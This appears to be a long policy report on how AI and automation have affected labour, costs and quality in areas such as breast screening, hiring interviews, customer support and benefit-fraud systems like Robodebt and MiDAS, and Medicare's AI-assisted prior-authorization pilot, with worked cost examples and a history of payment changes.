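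Few American firms have used AI to replace people outright. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a Census Bureau survey in which 66% of firms using AI used it only to help with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms, and cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business. About one business in ten answered the survey.

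None of these surveys followed customers or patients.

### Swedish breast screening with 44% fewer readings

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

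In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on the marks only after looking at the scan without them. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests, and they could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

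*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

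| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

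The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the rate with AI had to be less than 20% above the rate with double reading. It was 12% lower, and the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met that standard, but the trial didn't establish that AI prevents such cancers.

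AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards (82 against 93). Groups this large should have started with nearly the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a growing tumour early can save a life, but treatment only does harm if the tumour would never have caused trouble.

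The types of cancer found are mostly reassuring. Radiologists with AI found no more of the low-grade early growths that are least likely to spread than the double-reading group did, and they found more invasive cancers of the more dangerous subtypes (98 compared with 77). But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 with double reading to 100 with AI. The next round of screening should show how far the double-reading group catches up in the number of cancers found.

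### Why fewer readings found more cancers

Hernström and colleagues think the gain in cancer detection came partly from when radiologists saw the AI's output. They designed the process so that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them look harder. Earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used other software and fitted it into the process differently, found only 4–5% more cancers. Practice may also have helped, since the gain rose from about 20% over the first 80,000 women to 29% over the whole trial. However, none of the radiologists except the lead researcher knew the early results.

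The radiologists also rejected many of the software's flags, calling back only 39% of the women in the group it rated riskiest. If the sites had called back everyone in that group, about 400 more women would have gone for tests, on top of the 1,110 who did.

At the imaging clinic's price of $30 a reading, double reading would cost about $62 a woman and the AI-supported process about $35, so a screening programme would save money if the software cost less than $27 a woman. A clinic that earned a $10 margin on every reading would make about $9 less profit a woman with the AI-supported process, even if the software were free. Hernström and colleagues were still working out whether the real process is cost-effective, which depends on the price of the software.

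MASAI doesn't support the plan that Mitchell Katz described for New York's public hospitals, in which no radiologist would read scans that AI classified as normal. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan. The software was set up to give about 70% of scans a low score. Skipping the radiologist's reading of those scans would have saved perhaps 37,000 more readings, but the trial doesn't show how many more cancers would have been missed. The trial also tested one AI product on one make of scanner, in a country that calls back relatively few women.

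Results from routine use in Germany are consistent with this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that screening with AI detected 17.6% more cancers without calling back more women. The study was not randomized, so part of the difference could come from which scans got AI.

### AI that interviews job applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied the use of AI for a whole step of the hiring process, the job interview. PSG Global Solutions recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Over three months in 2025, it randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview by a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' own interview guide and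 told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standard test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test before making the hiring decision.

Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. But 48% of the recruiters surveyed had predicted that fewer of the AI's interviewees would stay, and 13% had predicted that more would.

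The additional offers alone would prove little, because recruiters might have been more lenient with applicants they hadn't spoken to, and they did give those applicants higher interview scores. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month, so the additional offers didn't go to worse hires. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in *Voice AI in Firms*, a revised version of the paper, that the people hired were no less productive. However, a month is a short test in an industry where, by some estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year.

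The 2026 version attributes the gain to consistency. Recruiters each run interviews a little differently, which adds noise to the information used in hiring decisions. The AI covered the required topics slightly more often (in 42% of interviews, against 39%) and drew out more of the kinds of exchange associated with job offers. About 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of calls had technical problems. But 78% of applicants who could choose chose the AI, and the rate of reported gender discrimination was 3.3% with the AI and 6.0% with recruiters.

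The savings were less impressive than the hiring results. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. Setting up the AI system costs another $10,000. At the middle price, the company would need almost 24,000 interviews to break even, and at the highest it never would. Hiring with AI interviews also took a median of 22 days instead of 19, because recruiters were slow to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Where recruiters earn more, the AI pays for itself much sooner.

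After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company. A second field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), found that more candidates passed a later interview when AI had conducted the first one, but it has no data on how they performed once hired.

### AI that helps customer support agents

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The agents' company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) reports that novices gained up to 34%, while the most experienced agents gained little.

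An agent who resolves 14% more issues an hour costs about 12% less per issue. On quality, *Empowering Business Transformation* reports that customers' messages became more positive and that fewer agents quit. But customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little on average, according to Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI in Action*. They have since run a similar test at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba.

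Alibaba's shopping site Taobao gets about 400,000 requests a day for help with returns, refunds and similar problems. A chatbot tries first, and workers handle what it can't resolve. Alibaba randomly gave some of those workers an assistant that suggested what was wrong and what to offer the customer. They could use, change or ignore its suggestions.

Agents who used the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. A manager who looked only at ratings would have reported that quality rose, even though customers were no more likely to have their problem solved.

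The fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment also did worse with the assistant, which the average doesn't show. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think this disrupted a way of working that had served those agents well.

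At both companies, the assistant helped agents without taking over their decisions. Neither study shows what would happen if a company used the extra speed to employ fewer agents, which is where the main savings would come from.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, used AI to employ fewer people. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2024). Finextra reports that Klarna's headcount fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to cut it to 2,000.

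In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, and he promised that there would be "always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

The reversal was smaller than it sounds. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents, and one aim of hiring them was to replace workers at outside contractors. Customer Experience Dive reports that the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since its launch, and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according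 to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

Klarna's chief executive says that quality fell, but the company's published figures indicate that service improved. Both could be true if the AI assistant does well on simple questions, which make up most of the average, and badly on disputed payments or fraud. Repeat-contact rates for the difficult cases alone would show whether this is so.

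The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed all 45 customer service job cuts it had announced after introducing an AI "voice bot". Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank announced the cuts in July 2025 and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and it let the staff stay, move to another role or leave, according to The Nightly.

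By the bank's own figure, the bot cut 2,000 calls a week, which is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs, or nine a working day. That should have raised doubts about the job cuts. Unless each call took most of an hour or the staff also did a lot of other work, the bot had not freed up 45 people's time. The bank had misjudged how much work was left, but the dispute doesn't show whether the bot answered callers well.

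*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) calls this kind of retreat "quality-driven reversion", in which an organisation undoes or redesigns automation because quality or reliability has dropped too far. Klarna partly fits this description, and the Commonwealth Bank fits it less well because a union and a tribunal case forced the change.

### Where the difficult cases go

Whether AI replaces human work or adds to it doesn't explain which results were good and which were bad. AI replaced almost half the readings in Sweden and the interviewer in the Philippines, and neither change made results measurably worse. At Alibaba, AI only added suggestions, and the best agents did worse.

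Measurement matters more. The Swedish researchers and the recruitment company kept a comparison group and tracked what happened to people afterwards. By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna judged its change mostly on cost. But organisations that agree to a randomised trial are probably more careful than most, and adopters that never check quality leave researchers no data on it. The trials show that saving labour doesn't have to lower quality, but not how often it does.

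The Swedish process also shifted the remaining labour towards the scans most likely to show cancer, and the imaging clinic could do something similar. Suppose one scan in five is difficult. Tool A and the human reader both make one error per 100 easy scans, but on difficult scans tool A makes 11 errors per 100 and the human makes 6. If tool A reads every scan first and passes the difficult ones to the human, the clinic pays $15 for every scan plus $30 for each difficult one.

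| Who reads | Cost per scan | Errors per 100 scans | Clinic's margin | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | $30 | 2 | $10 | $50 |
| Tool A | $15 | 3 | $25 | $45 |
| Tool A, then the human for difficult scans | $21 | 2 | $19 | $41 |

The last option is as accurate as the human reader, $9 a scan cheaper, and slightly better for society than tool B at $42. It works only if tool A can recognise a difficult scan. The clinic would still rather leave the difficult scans to tool A, which earns it another $6 a scan but costs patients $10. A penalty of just over $600 an error would remove that incentive, while making tool B more profitable than tool A alone would take a penalty of $850.

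## What happened when public programmes automated to save money

The AI in the Swedish and Philippine trials saved money by replacing hours of work. Governments also automate to pay out less, by refusing unnecessary treatment or reclaiming benefits from people who weren't entitled to them. Like a private insurer, a government then gains from wrongful refusals, because they appear in its accounts as savings.

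### How Medicare's WISeR vendors earn money

Since January 2026 Medicare has paid companies to look for unnecessary treatment. Private insurers routinely require doctors to get approval before certain treatments, a practice called prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, seldom requires this, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Medicare is now testing prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which runs until the end of 2031. A different company reviews the requests in each state and can use AI.

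The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), so there is probably waste to find. A doctor sends the patient's records to the company, which should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The doctor can also treat the patient first and have the company review the claim afterwards, but then risks not being paid.

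CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the company's payment for each request it refuses:

Payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × m

B is the regional benchmark, the average Medicare recently spent when a patient in that area had the treatment, excluding the patient's own share. The discount, d, is the proportion of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that companies aren't paid for savings Medicare was making anyway. The quality multiplier, m, depends on a score for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. The table uses a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5%.

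| Company's quality score | Quality multiplier | Payment for refusing | Payment for approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $237.50 | $0 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $225.63 | $0 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $213.75 | $0 |

The worst possible score cuts the company's $237.50 payment for a refusal by $23.75, while the company gets nothing if it approves the request. In ACCESS, by comparison, half of Medicare's payment depends on patients' results.

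CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company bears the cost of each resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient and treatment. It earns nothing if it approves the request on resubmission or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal, and CMS takes back anything it has already paid. CMS can also audit companies, withhold payment or remove them from the pilot.

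Whether these rules make wrong refusals unprofitable depends on how often doctors and patients contest them. Suppose software approves requests at almost no cost, while a clinician's review of a refusal costs the company $40 and a resubmission costs another $40. Based on the figures in the table, a company with a good score earns $197.50 after costs from a wrong refusal that nobody contests and loses $80 on one that a doctor gets reversed. Leaving audits aside, wrong refusals are therefore profitable as long as doctors get fewer than about 71% of them reversed.

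The formula also does not account for what happens to the patient after a refusal. Dorota Gribbin, a physician in New Jersey, told KFF Health News that one of her patients went to hospital for more expensive care before authorization for a back procedure arrived. If a patient did the same after a refusal, the company would still be paid as if Medicare had saved the full benchmark.

The imaging clinic's payer could hire a reviewer on similar terms, paying it $10 (25% of the $40 fee) for each scan it refused. If the clinic uses tool A, the reviewer would earn that $10 both for refusing a low-risk person, who is $10 better off on average without the scan, and for refusing someone who needs a scan, who is $70 worse off without it.

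Hanson (2026) points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's ordinary contractors don't have this problem, because Medicare pays them what their reviews cost. They also have no financial reason to look hard for waste.

### Fewer treatments and long waits

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country in *Changes in Service Use Following the Introduction of AI-Enabled Prior Authorization* (*JAMA*, October 2026), using electronic health records from the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The table gives the changes relative to other states, as reported in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

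| Treatment | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | –21% | –9% | –15% |
| Other targeted treatments | –21% | –18% | About –20% |
| Treatments CMS planned to include but left out | | | No significant change |

The last row makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the fall, since some other change in the six states would probably have affected those treatments too. Part of the gap comes from growth in the other states. Before adjustment, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*).

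The study doesn't separate patients whose requests a company refused from those whose doctors never asked. The effect on injections more than halved by the second quarter, perhaps because companies fixed early problems or doctors learned what to write. In *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026), Barnett said the extra work may end up producing "relatively little change in who gets care".

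The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records on the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes roughly the first thousand pages. One prior authorization request went unanswered for 83 days. In the first three months, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved.

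CMS wrote warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson. New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, had 459 decision letters outstanding, some for 23 days. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent none. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". It threatened to withhold payment from Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical decisions.

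The backlogs look more like the result of poor preparation than of profit-seeking, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered. CMS announced the pilot only about six months before it began. According to EFF, Innovaccer warned a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. If it did approve every request, any early fall in treatment in Ohio came from paperwork or doctors' expectations, not from refusals.

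Virtix's refusals are harder to explain. All six companies work under the same formula, so it alone can't account for the differences between them. Virtix may have been more eager to refuse, or it may have received worse paperwork or applied the rules more strictly. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, notes that the findings behind CMS's later corrective action against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

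Some doctors suspect AI errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet received a refusal citing numbness. The head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. The companies say people make the final decisions.

Neither the *JAMA* study nor the released records show whether patients' health got better or worse. The study counts treatments, and Neprash says it can't show whether the missed ones were wasteful or necessary. The records include messages from Ohio doctors about patients crying in pain while they waited. These are good evidence that delays hurt some people, but they don't show how many, or what happened to patients whose treatment a company refused. Finding out how patients' health changed would mean following those who were refused and similar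 patients in other states, and comparing their pain, mobility and hospital visits.

Congress may end the pilot before anyone does this. A House committee voted in June to bar federal money for it, but Congress later passed a temporary spending law that left it running. That law expires on December 11, 2026.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The 2015 budget included expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, and later additions raised the total to almost A$4.8 billion.

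Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for six months and truthfully report no income. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. Staff used to ask employers about such mismatches. Under Robodebt the student had to find her old payslips, and if she couldn't, the department billed her using the average. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

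About one in five people who received the early letters turned out to owe nothing once they sent in their records. That figure understates the problem, because the law didn't allow the department to prove a debt by averaging alone. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement of the victims' class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Some of those people may have owed something, but nobody had established how much.

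The errors harmed people who had been poor enough to need benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It also heard that a government lawyer had advised in 2014 that averaging wasn't consistent with the law, yet the proposal to the cabinet said no new legislation was needed.

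The commission estimated that the scheme actually saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and then unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 a scandal over fraudulent claims led ministers to demand tougher checks. There was no headline savings target like Australia's, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

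The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the riskiest by hand without knowing why they had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because those parents used the same suspect childcare agency.

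The consequences were far worse because, for years, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. A family that received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of its own contribution had to repay the full €10,000. The court abandoned this reading only in October 2019.

No inquiry has produced a reliable error rate. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had asked for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Those parents came forward themselves, so the proportion is a poor guide to the error rate among everyone the authority checked. Low-income families lost most, because they received the largest allowances and so had the most to repay.

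In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government offered each victim at least €30,000. It first estimated the total cost of redress at about €500 million, but that cost has since passed €5 billion.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan introduced a US$47 million computer system, MiDAS, to run its unemployment insurance in October 2013. The journalist Robert Charette described its effects in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The savings were to come partly from cutting staff, and the state's unemployment agency shed about a third of its workforce. State law also let the agency charge people four times what they had obtained by fraud, and its income from these charges rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

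MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they hadn't worked. When the figures didn't match, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account. Many people had stopped claiming long before and never checked the account. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the agency could take the money it said they owed from their wages and tax refunds.

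The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had taken part and reversed about 44%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. But if 44% of findings were wrong even with staff involved, requiring a person to take part is weak protection, and WISeR's main safeguard is such a requirement.

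Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022, up to nine years after it made the accusations, it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### Incentives, bad law and bad design

These programmes had several faults, and a better incentive would have fixed only some of them. In Australia, income averaging would have been unlawful even if the government had wanted only the correct amount from each person. In the Netherlands, an honest official with a perfect fraud detector would still have had to demand €10,000 over a missing €200. In Michigan, treating silence as guilt and asking people questions where they wouldn't see them were design choices.

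The incentive helps to explain why the faults lasted. An Australian minister who stopped Robodebt would have left a shortfall in a budget that already included its savings. Michigan's agency had little reason to ask why its penalties had multiplied. The Dutch authority could justify its checks by the money they brought in, whether or not the parents had done anything wrong. In all three countries, the organisation that made the errors also received the money from them, and had to repay it only after people with little money or legal help had fought for it.

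WISeR has a sounder legal basis in some respects, because CMS hasn't changed what Medicare covers and patients keep their usual rights of appeal. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect, according to Hanson. WISeR's financial incentive is more direct than that of any of the older programmes, because a private company earns a payment for each refusal.

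### A programme that asked people what they received

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh also automated to stop money going to the wrong people, with good results. Officials were stealing part of the wages and pensions that the government paid to poor villagers. The state replaced paper records with smartcards that checked recipients' fingerprints at each payment. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. They published the results in 2016 as *Building State Capacity*.

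After two years, in the places that got the cards first, workers on the public employment scheme were receiving their wages sooner and spending less time collecting them. The amount that went missing between the government and the workers fell by about 40%. The government spent no more than before, so the recovered money went to the workers. The time they saved was worth about as much as the system cost. Most people who used the cards preferred them to the old method.

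Muralidharan and colleagues later tested a similar technology in the state of Jharkhand, where the government made fingerprint checks compulsory for people collecting subsidised food. The checks alone didn't reduce theft, and people who hadn't previously registered an ID lost about 10% of their benefits. When officials later used the new transaction data to cut shops' grain supplies, theft fell a great deal, but people also received significantly less food.

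Andhra Pradesh had introduced the cards mainly to get payments to people reliably, and it still paid people who had no working card. Jharkhand put stopping theft first, and anyone whose fingerprints or registration failed could go without. If the researchers had looked only at government spending, Jharkhand's later changes would have looked like a success. They found the losses because they visited households, asked what people had received, and compared the answers with the official records. Medicare could do the same for WISeR by surveying people six months after a company refused their treatment.

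## How earlier payment changes affected the use of medical technology

Doctors in Medicare's WISeR states gave fewer steroid injections within three months of the new approval rules. For the proposals for rewarding better AI to work, clinics and hospitals would have to respond in a more specific way, by choosing different technology when payers change what they pay for. Medicare's payment rules have changed the financial case for new technology several times since the 1980s. Researchers have often been able to see what hospitals and doctors then bought, but they have less often measured whether patients were better off.

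### Fixed payments for hospital stays

Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for a share of whatever they spent, based on the proportion of their patient days that were for people on Medicare. From October 1983, it paid a fixed amount for each admission, depending on the diagnosis. Officials wanted to slow the growth in spending, and experts generally expected hospitals to buy less new technology.

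Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, point out that Medicare's fixed payment covered only operating costs, mostly staff. For the first eight years, Medicare kept reimbursing its share of the cost of buildings and equipment. Suppose Medicare patients accounted for half of a hospital's patient days. Before the change, a nurse paid $40,000 a year and a scanner costing $40,000 a year each cost the hospital $20,000 after reimbursement. Afterwards, the nurse cost the full $40,000, while the scanner still cost $20,000.

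The study compared about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986. Medicare accounted for 38% of patient days at the average hospital, but the share varied a lot, and hospitals with a larger share had more reason to change. Hospitals with larger and smaller shares mostly followed similar trends before 1984 and diverged afterward. Within three years, the ratio of capital costs to operating costs had risen by about 10% at the average hospital.

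That rise came from spending less on labour. Operating costs at the average hospital fell by about 2.6% a year relative to a hospital with no Medicare patients, while capital costs did not change significantly. But hospitals did change how they used their capital budgets. The average hospital added about one more facility, such as a blood bank or a CT scanner, to the 25 it already had. Of ten advanced technologies, three clearly spread faster: CT scanners, open-heart surgery and neonatal intensive care. The result for neonatal care is surprising, since newborns aren't on Medicare. Acemoglu and Finkelstein suggest that hospitals had some freedom to decide which costs to assign to Medicare patients, or that managers turned their attention to patients who had become relatively more profitable.

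The estimate for the capital ratio is less solid than the one for facilities. About 15% of hospitals, such as children's and psychiatric hospitals, were exempt from the change. Excluding them cuts the estimated effect on the ratio to about a third of its size but hardly changes the estimated effect on the number of facilities. Hospitals responded in much the same way whether they were public, non-profit or for-profit, and whether or not they had a local competitor. Payment incentives therefore probably influence charitable hospitals as well as imaging clinics.

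Acemoglu and Finkelstein did not measure the quality of care. Patients' stays became shorter, and earlier research they cite found no substantial harm to health, but nobody showed that the additional machines made patients healthier.

A payer could repeat the 1983 arrangement with AI by fixing the clinic's fee and reimbursing its software separately. Either tool would then cost the clinic nothing, while the human reader would still cost it $30. The clinic would replace the reader, and it would no longer save $17 by choosing tool A over tool B. It would have no financial reason to choose tool B either, but a small reward for accuracy would be enough to make it do so. The payer would then pay the extra $17 a scan for tool B, and harm to patients would fall by $20 a scan.

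### Computer-aided mammography

Medicare paid separately for an earlier kind of assistive AI. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. The Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998, but radiologists hardly used it at first. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, as Congress had required, and raised the payment in 2002.

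Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for around 5% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001 and about 27% two years later, according to *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010). By 2008 the share was 74%. These figures compare use before and after Medicare's payment change, without a comparison group of clinics that the change didn't affect. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which makes the software easier to run. Still, the software had been on sale for three years before use took off, so the payment change probably explains much of the rise.

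Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether computer-aided detection made mammogram readings more accurate. They compared mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, some with the software and some without, and checked cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

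| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Radiologists with the software did find more early growths confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it), but they did not find more invasive cancers.

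Clinics may have used the software on women whose mammograms were harder to read, which would make it look worse than it was. To account for differences between radiologists, Lehman and colleagues also looked at the 107 who read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but it is plausible, since other research had found that radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible growth when the software hadn't marked it. The software also produced many false marks. On an optimistic estimate, it would help find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

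Earlier studies had already raised doubts about the software. A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton examined 43 American mammography centres, seven of which had introduced it. Biopsies at those seven rose by 19.7%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. The National Cancer Institute reported the study's estimate that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. That estimate assumes the tiny rise in cancers found was real, but it could have been due to chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found that the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at centres that adopted the software, while the share of cancers caught stayed the same.

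Another team, however, found that the software helped a single radiologist catch more cancers with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The team's lead researcher, Gromet, argued that most practices couldn't afford to have two radiologists read every scan and that the software offered a comparable benefit. Gromet's argument is close to the one for tool A, but it depends on the software improving a single radiologist's reading, and the larger studies found that it didn't.

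By 2015, Medicare paid about $7 each time a radiologist used computer-aided detection software on a mammogram, and many private insurers paid more than $20. These payments came to over $400 million a year. From 2017, new billing codes included the software in the fee for the mammogram. For about 15 years before that, radiologists had received a separate payment for using it, whether or not it helped them find more cancers.

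The mammography case supports the proposals in that a few dollars a scan was apparently enough to change what most clinics did. But it counts against a simple version of them, because the payment rewarded use and so spread software that didn't help. The same payment would have spread the better software from the Swedish screening trial just as readily.

Requiring insurers to cover a technology can also increase its use. Some American states have made insurers pay for digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays. Richman, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Insurance Coverage Mandates and the Adoption of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, studied 9.6 million screening mammograms and found that these laws were associated with more use and a lower price. Patients' own payments didn't fall, so savings for patients don't explain the increase.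 Clinics may have been more willing to buy the machines once they could count on insurers to pay for the scans. The study didn't measure how many cancers the clinics found.

### Remote patient monitoring

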